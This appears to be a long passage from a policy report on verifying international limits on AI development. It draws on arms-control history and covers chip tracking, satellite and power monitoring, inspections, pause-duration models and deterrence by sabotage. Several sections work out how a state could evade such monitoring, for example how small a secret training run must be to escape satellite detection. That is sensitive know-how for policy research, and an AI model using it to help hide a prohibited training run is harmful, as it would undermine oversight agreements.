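Either side could leave the Interim Agreement by giving six months' notice and explaining which "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. The United States used a similar clause to withdraw from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

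### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected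 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Detection took seventeen years, far too long for the fear of being caught to deter cheating. Still, the deception harmed the United States less than one might expect. Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty, and American leaders relied on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors believed the same, the lack of inspections did harm both by letting Moscow cheat and by leaving Washington unable to prove its own compliance.

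Even after the Soviet programme became known, the American government resisted inspections. In 1991 it opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection protocol, partly because inspectors might expose the secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The crew holding the weapon can't arm it without a code from higher command, and neither can a thief or a rogue officer. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, hoping Soviet officials would take notice. The 2021 commission says the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

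The Soviet Union did not have to promise anything, and American officials could not check whether it installed the locks. They had little need to check, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear losing control of a weapon. Soviet weapons eventually had blocking devices, but it is unclear how much American help contributed. This kind of sharing works where each side is safer if the other has the technology, and it does not require either side to give up a weapon.

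### Why inspections are so hard to accept

Governments seldom let a rival's inspectors go anywhere they want, even to prove their own honesty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the rival where and how to attack. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it learns.

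In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. Each period of secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. The deal collapses if the cheater is caught or if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons are then obvious. The chance of collapse is λ + τ(1 − λ), which is 55 percent if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. A state tempted to cheat weighs the chance of a military gain against the cost of arming and the risk of losing the deal's benefits. Doubling λ to 0.2 doubles the chance of that gain but raises the chance of losing the deal only to 60 percent. A country that can arm quickly therefore needs closer watching.

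If satellites and spies are enough to monitor compliance, rivals can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the monitored state admits inspectors or hands over information. Suppose a government will keep its word if it faces at least a 60 percent chance of being caught, and its rival won't exploit the inspections unless they are intrusive enough to raise that chance above 80 percent. Any level of inspection that keeps the chance between 60 and 80 percent will work. If the rival would exploit anything above 50 percent, no level works, and both sides bear the cost of arming although each would prefer a deal.

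Coe and Vaynman tested this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could tell which it was making. Britain resisted inspectors partly because they would discover how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy department called "the bareness of the cupboard".

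Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

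The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful case. These missiles moved on vehicles, so satellites could lose track of them. The Reagan administration first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors inside American defence plants. It later designed a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory, which showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to conceal waste and incompetence.

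That last detail suggests that leaders can misjudge the danger of inspections, and that a change of leaders can matter as much as a new sensor. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in a 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, arguing that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The honest side would spot a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This looks too optimistic for a pause in AI development. A government that had stopped its own programme would need time to restart it, and would meanwhile be worse off than if it had kept going. Coe and Vaynman largely avoid this difficulty by assuming in their model that neither side can arm very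 much before the other reacts.

### Missiles, weapon software and data centres

Coe and Vaynman's theory roughly predicts what happened with missiles. Silos are large and don't move, so governments could verify limits on them using satellites alone. They could limit mobile missiles only once they had a way to inspect them that revealed little else. Coe and Vaynman used these cases to test the theory, so its predictions about AI are more interesting than its fit with missiles.

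The outlook for limits on weapon software is poor. Coe and Vaynman argue that cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships because they are small and hard to tell from civilian products. The software that lets a drone attack without permission is similarly hard to limit. The 2021 commission worried about letting foreign inspectors read weapon code, which shows the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets. Governments could still sign a ban without inspections, as they did for biological weapons.

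Data centres fall somewhere in between. The largest are huge buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and they take many months to build. Two governments could probably agree to limit their number or size and do much of the checking by satellite. But satellite images can't show what the chips are working on. If an agreement allowed medical research but banned the training of a more powerful general model, inspectors would have to examine the computing work itself, and they might learn how the model was built or what the armed forces were using it for.

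Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore implies that it will be easier to limit how much compute each country has than how it uses that compute. A limit on the amount of compute would have the same weakness as the missile freeze, because AI developers would try to get more capability out of each chip, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

The risk of inspections also depends on who owns the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites run by civilian firms with no security role, in countries where a free press already reports a good deal. Many American data centres fit that description better than Chinese ones do, so China would probably think it was giving up more by allowing inspections. But both militaries now buy commercial AI, and secret work may be done in the same building as ordinary business. An agreement could exempt military sites, much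 as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. A government that meant to cheat would then train its model at an exempt site, unless satellites could show that every exempt site was too small for the training.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons they owned. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government that agreed to a limit would have to impose it on firms with a lot of money at stake. Those firms would object to inspectors for the same reason drug companies did in 2001, which was the risk of exposing trade secrets. They would have more reason to object, because a thief who copied a model's files would have most of what made it valuable.

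AI is also useful in civilian life, whereas missile silos had little use outside the armed forces. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma, in which governments want to curb a costly military competition without losing valuable civilian products. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1920s could have made land armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles. No government would have accepted that, and few today would give up the economic benefits of AI to make its military uses easier to monitor.

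Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. An agreement to delete AI models would be harder to verify, because no inspector could confirm that a company had deleted every copy.

AI also improves much faster than missile forces grew. A country needed years to build enough silos to upset the balance, so six months' notice of withdrawal left plenty of time to respond. In AI, six months is about the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

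*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long a pause in AI development could last. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could go faster every month, and after two years catching up would take less than six months. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, because deterring a secret advance then requires more monitoring than the two countries are willing to pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspections also exposed military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman fear, the agreement would probably fail sooner.

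People who think limits on AI could still work reply that AI depends on physical hardware. A copied model is useless without chips to run it, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and a power supply that is hard to hide. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start from sales records and count the chips in each data centre. Counting would also help with Gan's problem, because the time needed to catch up shrinks mainly as compute grows. If two governments agreed to stop adding chips as well as to stop training stronger models, that time would shrink much more slowly.

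The count of chips would have gaps, because American officials have struggled to track even the chips their own companies export, and China makes more of its own each year. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, though, imperfect monitoring would be enough if it made a government expect that a secret project big enough to matter would probably be found, and a few hundred missing chips would not be enough to train a frontier model.

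This reply is much weaker for autonomous weapons, because a drone can run its targeting software on a cheap chip that is also used in civilian products. A ban on such software would therefore resemble the ban on biological weapons more than the limits on missiles.

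## How limits on AI development could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would have to limit something each could check in the other's country. They mainly fear dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure from outside, so they would have to limit a proxy, such as the number of chips, the size of training runs, the uses of finished models or the research behind new ones.

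### What an agreement could limit

Limits on chips are the easiest to verify, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what they compute. But a cap on chips is crude, because it would restrict drug research as much as weapons development, and a developer could still use all its permitted chips on the one model that everyone was worried about.

The leading proposals therefore limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that set a ceiling. Two put it at 10^27 operations, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 had used about 5×10^26 operations, which is half the highest ceiling and 500 times the lowest.

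*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes the lowest ceiling. It would also require supervision of clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for. That is difficult because training a model and running a finished one both consist of basic arithmetic. The main difference is scale. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

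Limits on use are the hardest to check, because a finished model can run on few chips. An agreement might let a model help doctors but forbid anyone to use it to design biological weapons or better AI. Inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster that could run the model and find out what its users were doing. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult and would rather stop anyone from training a dangerous model at all. Deleting one afterwards would not reassure a rival, because a copy would fit on a portable drive. The best open models take up only about a terabyte.

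Governments could also set limits on what models can do and test each other's models against them. Such limits would most directly address what governments fear. Secure hardware might let them confirm that the tested model is the one a company uses, without exposing the model's contents. But it could not show that the company had no other model, and the science of testing AI is still young.

### Finding the chips

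*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from MIRI, is the broadest survey of verification methods. It estimates how feasible each method is and how soon it could be ready, assuming two governments that want an agreement but might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

| Method | What it shows | Feasibility and time needed | What the monitored country gives away |
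|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Who owns declared chips and where they are | High, under 1 year | Size and location of its computing sites |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | High, under 1 year | Only what is visible from above |
| Inspectors counting chips | Whether declared chips are in place | High, under 1 year | Layout and equipment of each site |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train a large model together | High, under 1 year | Network layout, but no code |
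| Power and network "signatures" | Whether chips are still doing approved work | High, under 2 years | Code, for a short time |
| Re-running samples of past work | Whether records of training are true | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Code, data and models, unless a trusted site protects them |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | High, 2 to 4 years | Approximate locations |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip is doing | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Little, if nobody has tampered with them |
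| Tracking experts | Whether skilled people have joined a secret project | High, under 1 year | Their whereabouts, and possibly what they know |

These estimates date from November 2024, and the waiting times get shorter only if someone does the work. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for tracking new chips and controlling declared sites as proposed but not finalised.

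Verification would start with a registry in which data centre operators report which chips they own and where they keep them, and update their entries after every sale. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the data centre, but they would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

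Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count, expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Barnett adds that a government might stockpile chips before expected limits took effect.

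#### Satellites and electricity records

Analysts can search for undeclared data centres from above, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre a tenth that size is harder to identify because its cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips can fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

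Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw steady power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories show the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to examine one at a time, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need power companies to cooperate, whereas a government can use its satellites without anyone's permission.

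Outsiders can learn a lot about a site that nobody is hiding. A November 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A government that concealed a site would be much harder to catch, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings.

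#### Inspectors on site

At declared sites, inspectors would check the identity of a random sample of chips, install cameras and watch the exits so that nobody moved chips between visits. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on similar monitoring at missile factories. Inspectors would not need access to code, but a rival would learn where the chips are and how well they are guarded, which governments would probably not allow at military sites. Scher and Thiergart propose that each country gather its chips at fewer sites. This would reduce the work of monitoring, but an attacker would also need to hit fewer targets.

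### Finding out what the chips are doing

The simplest way to prove that chips are not training a model is to show that they have no electricity. Inspectors could confirm this today, but the country would also be unable to use the chips for anything else.

A less drastic method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. This would make large training runs impractical, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data during training. Chatbots would keep working because they send out only text. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading the code.

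Scher and Thiergart think slow links between chips may be one of the best options if governments need verification soon. Slow links would hamper models that produce images or video, and the method could stop working if researchers found ways to train models with much less communication between chips. Researchers were already making progress on this in 2024, which is also why small data centres might need monitoring.

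#### Records of past work

Operators could instead keep a log of everything their chips do and let inspectors test samples of it. For a training run, the log would include snapshots of the model at intervals and the data used in between. An inspector would start from one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matched the next snapshot. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. The operator would then add up the confirmed work and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run.

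Estimates of how many operations a run takes are not exact. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that should take 10^25 operations might take 1.5×10^25, and a dishonest operator could exploit the difference.

The bigger problem is secrecy, since the log would contain the model and the code that produced it. Scher and Thiergart think a government might come to guard these as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. The re-running would have to take place in a data centre that both countries trusted to report only whether the log was true, and Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order". They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine secret material and report only the answer. Rendall and colleagues also expect advanced AI to help monitor arms control agreements. But the two governments distrust each other's chips, so they would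 not easily agree on an AI system to carry out inspections.

Inspectors could spend less time examining the code by reading it once while measuring how much power the chips drew and how much data they exchanged, then checking only that those measurements stayed the same. They would have to read the code again whenever the operator substantially changed its models.

#### Features built into chips

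Servers in known places could help verify a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. A quick reply means the chip is nearby, because signals take time to travel. Each chip would need a secret key so that no other chip could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would keep the key safe from a determined government.

They are more hopeful about putting a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could log the chip's work, or stop the chip unless an international regulator regularly renewed its licence. They estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop, and that making enough units and fitting them to existing chips would take another year.

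A device on the chips could reveal less than any inspector would, and it could control even chips whose location nobody knew. But each country would have to believe that the other had not hidden a backdoor in it. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain backdoors, and this device would be able to shut those chips down.

### People who know

A secret project needs staff as well as chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI or design the chips for it, so a rival might notice if many of them disappeared from public view. Interviews and protected whistleblowers can also reveal what cameras can't, such as a project's purpose.

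But insiders can take many years to come forward, as they did in the Soviet biological weapons programme. An engineer in China would probably run a much greater risk by speaking up than one in California. Interviews also expose information beyond whether a country is complying, because anyone who can describe a secret project well enough to clear it of suspicion also knows how it works.

Inspectors would rely most heavily on information from people if an agreement restricted research, because counting chips does not show whether somebody has thought of a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, both of which help inspectors. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research, in which case interviews with human researchers would reveal much less.

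### A training run that gets easier to hide

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10^27 operations or more, and a government tried to carry one out in secret over 90 days. A chip that delivers 4×10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3.1×10^21 in that time, so the run would need about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 450 megawatts. A site that large would be very hard to hide from satellites. With a tenth of the chips, the run would take 900 days, so inspectors would not have to find every chip.

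But better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, the same ability would take only about 36,000 chips and 50 megawatts two years later.

The true rate may be much faster. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it was between twofold and fiftyfold. The last column below shows how long it would take for the secret run's power use to fall below 10 megawatts, where satellite detection becomes unreliable.

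| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after two years | Power after two years | Time until the run needs under 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 80,000 | 113 megawatts | 5.5 years |
| Threefold (assumed above) | 36,000 | 50 megawatts | 3.5 years |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 1.7 years |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's range) | 130 | 0.2 megawatts | 1 year |

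If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability fell tenfold each year, negotiators would have to lower the ceiling from 10^27 to 10^25 operations within two years to keep banning the same ability. A lower ceiling also covers more developers. The first model that Epoch AI believes took more than 10^26 operations to train came out in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

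Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the ranges of the estimates he collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed halved every two months. At that pace, about 90 chips would be enough after two years.

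An agreement might itself slow the decline in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the most important algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In experiments that Ho describes, switching from an older design to a modern one cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. If governments capped the size of training runs, gains of this kind would stop growing.

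That would help, but probably not enough to rely on. The experiments were tiny by today's standards, and their results would have to hold for runs at least 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks most of the progress comes from better training data, which developers could keep improving during a pause. They could also still train new models on the output of existing ones. This mainly helps developers catch up, which a country that was behind would want to do in secret.

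Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as training requires less compute, searching for hidden sites will be the first verification method to fail. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring declared sites will remain workable for longer. The initial count of chips is therefore very important. If it missed a million chips scattered among many owners, 320,000 of them would be unlikely to end up in a single training run. A run that needed only 3,200 chips would be easier to assemble, because it would use about a third of one percent of the missing chips.

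Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never agree to limit anything. Governments can recover scattered chips, though with difficulty, but they have no way to take back an algorithm that researchers already know.

### How long a pause could last

In the worked example, cheating gets easier because a given ability takes less and less compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the other half of the problem, which is that countries keep acquiring more compute. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* derives its 19-month limit on a pause by combining a model of how fast a cheater could catch up with a game-theory model of whether catching the cheater is worthwhile.

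While the two countries pause, the follower is six months behind and their compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the speed of research.

If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version, a follower whose own research moves at speed a, and which closes a share δ of the gap G each month, catches up in

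T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

If diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's speed when the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, twice its original six-month lag. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it adds chips, so a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

In this model, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, while its rival gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the rival starts developing again and both get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because the expected payoff from cheating (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1) is then about 2.5, the same as from pausing.

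As the catch-up time shrinks, monitors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, and faster monitoring costs more. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, a country that spends 1.5 gets monitoring that takes 18 months on average to catch a cheater.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
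|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after catching the follower cheating, the pause is worth keeping for only 11 months. It also lasts 11 months if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries promise to do the same safety research, and can verify that promise too, cooperation becomes more valuable and the pause lasts about 25 months.

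#### What the result depends on

The payoffs and the price of monitoring are invented, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. The general pattern, that growing compute leaves less time to respond to cheating, is more reliable.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the calculating governments in the model, but a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three. That would not reassure an American president who thought Chinese leaders might be reckless, or Chinese leaders who thought the same of an American president.

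How well the model fits the United States and China depends partly on how China keeps up. In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured this figure, which follows from the model's other assumptions. If the share were 41 percent, with the same six-month lag, the pause would last only two and a half months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would be worth starting unless monitoring became cheaper.

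By this reasoning, keeping China short of chips makes a pause easier to police, because it gives the United States more time to respond. But an American lead would also make China more tempted to cheat, because the follower gains less from a pause when the leader is more likely to win a race. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control that comes with winning, instead of half, the pause would end after 11 months.

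Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Cheating would then help the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, for example in a war.

More surprisingly, too much fear of disaster makes an agreement harder to enforce, even though that fear is a good reason to sign one. The threat that the other side will start racing again deters cheating. But in the scenario that Gan borrows, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting, and the follower would know it. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and by the eleventh month the pause is no longer worthwhile.

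Negotiators could decide in advance when a limit should end or loosen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the ceiling on training runs. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Governments would also need to verify that the conditions for changing a limit had been met. They could easily confirm that a date had passed, but this would not show whether AI was safe, and they could argue for years about whether researchers had made it safe enough.

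### What has changed since 2021

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the 2021 commission called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". That judgment still holds for weapon software, because a drone needs only a cheap chip and developers could probably train its targeting software with computing power well below any proposed ceiling. A secure processor might show that one drone was running approved software, but not what drones in another hangar were running. Scher and Thiergart left autonomous weapons to other researchers. CNAS (2022) thought that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible but that governments might still prohibit or regulate specific uses, and the new verification methods do little to change that.

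Large training runs have become easier to detect, partly because they have grown so much. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or about 600-fold in four years. A run one six-hundredth the size of the worked example would need only about 500 modern chips and 0.7 megawatts, too little for satellites to pick out. Frontier training now happens at a scale that a rival can see from space, and researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could do inside the facilities.

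Governments could start with registries, chip counts and limits on the speed of links between groups of chips, which need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for tools that do not exist yet. A country that wants to keep inspectors out has to wait for secure chips and trusted data centres, and by then a banned training run may need only a much smaller data centre.

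Even a well-enforced cap on AI training would not affect most of the military competition. Both armed forces could keep building drones and could adapt their existing models to fly them.

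## Restraint without a treaty

Governments may need years to agree on limits and build the means to check them, and by then a forbidden training run may be much easier to hide. Some writers have therefore looked for restraint that needs no agreement. A government might hold back because it expects a rival to wreck its project, or it might promise on its own not to misuse what it builds. Companies might also slow down voluntarily.

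### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the great powers can prevent one another from using superintelligence to dominate the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

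A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to overpower every other state, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone, so other states have reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to begin by spying on it. If what they learn alarms them, they can secretly hack the project to spoil a training run. If that fails, they can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort they can bomb it. A government that expects all this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence alone, so it holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff already exists, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

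The invented payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma give an idea of how reliable the threat has to be. A state that raced alone got 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. Suppose a rival finds and stops a lone racer with probability s, leaving the racer with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3s on average, so the threat deters racing if s is above one-third.

The rival must also be willing to attack. Being left behind is worth 0 to it, and stopping the project is worth 1. If an attack could start a war worth −6, the rival should attack only if it puts the chance of war below one in seven. A government that thinks its rival puts the chance higher than that will go ahead with its project.

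#### What Schmidt had changed his mind about

Much of the 2025 strategy was already in the commission's report. Schmidt and his co-authors still want chip factories in the United States, easier immigration for AI scientists and a secure supply of drones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) differs from the commission on how far ahead the United States should try to get. The commission believed that advances in AI build on themselves, and concluded that America had to stay in front. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from a stronger version of that belief and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, they will not let it finish, and it therefore opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the strategy as an example of deliberately preserving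 an international balance of AI capabilities.

Unlike the commission's plan, the newer strategy sets a limit on US aims. The United States could compete hard in chips, drones and ordinary AI, but would not try for total dominance. China could accept that more easily, provided both governments could tell what counts as trying for dominance. The strategy does not restrain the rest of the military competition, and its advice on drones would probably speed it up.

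#### Red lines, detection and escalation

A missile attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it isn't obvious which one should trigger sabotage. The most natural red line is AI that builds better AI, but this covers a wide range of activities, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, while a model that built its successor with no human involvement would be very different. Schmidt and his co-authors want the great powers to spell out in advance which projects would provoke which response. That would reduce misunderstandings, but each side would also know how far it could safely go, and a project that stopped just short of the line might need only weeks to cross it.

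Detection is also doubtful. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a new algorithm, so the strategy depends heavily on espionage. American companies are trying to make espionage harder. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 partly to protect the model's files better. Such security keeps out thieves, but it could also leave Beijing unsure what American developers are doing, in which case it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The three authors also propose inspections with the help of AI. Those would require the consent of the country being inspected, and therefore the negotiations that sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

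The scheme also risks war. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to respond if attacked, whereas this scheme requires it to strike first, in peacetime, at a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could lead a government into a confrontation without knowing that its own systems were already compromised. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. To limit the danger, the strategy calls for starting with covert attacks and for building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These steps make an attack less terrible and therefore easier to order. That strengthens the threat, but it also makes an attack based on bad intelligence more likely.

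Researchers disagree about whether a state would ever go this far. Patell and Guest put *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they read as saying that preventive conflict is very likely, at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other. If Burdette's group is right, war is less likely, but the deterrent is also weaker, because a threat that nobody expects a government to carry out will not stop a project.

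Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the approach in an article, arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja had not considered whether a state could deliberately earn that trust.

### A promise not to use the advantage

Patell works at GovAI and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both research organisations. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it gained AI that made this easy. They call such an attack "trampling". The restraint they have in mind applies only to how the United States uses AI, so the country could keep building more powerful systems.

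They expect some readers to see this as a concession to an adversary, but answer that the United States would be protecting itself, since a preventive war with a power close to its own strength would be extremely damaging even if it won. They also point out that at times in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

Anyone can promise to behave well, so a government that means it has to do something that a government planning to attack would not. One approach is to accept a cost. Patell and Guest divide costly signals into four kinds:

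- Tying hands means arranging to suffer later if the promise is broken, for example by making it in public.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, whatever happens afterwards.
- Installment costs are paid over time.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but shrink if the government follows through.

The other approach is a "foreclosure guarantee," a step that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. It requires less trust than a costly signal, because a rival would not need to know what American leaders wanted.

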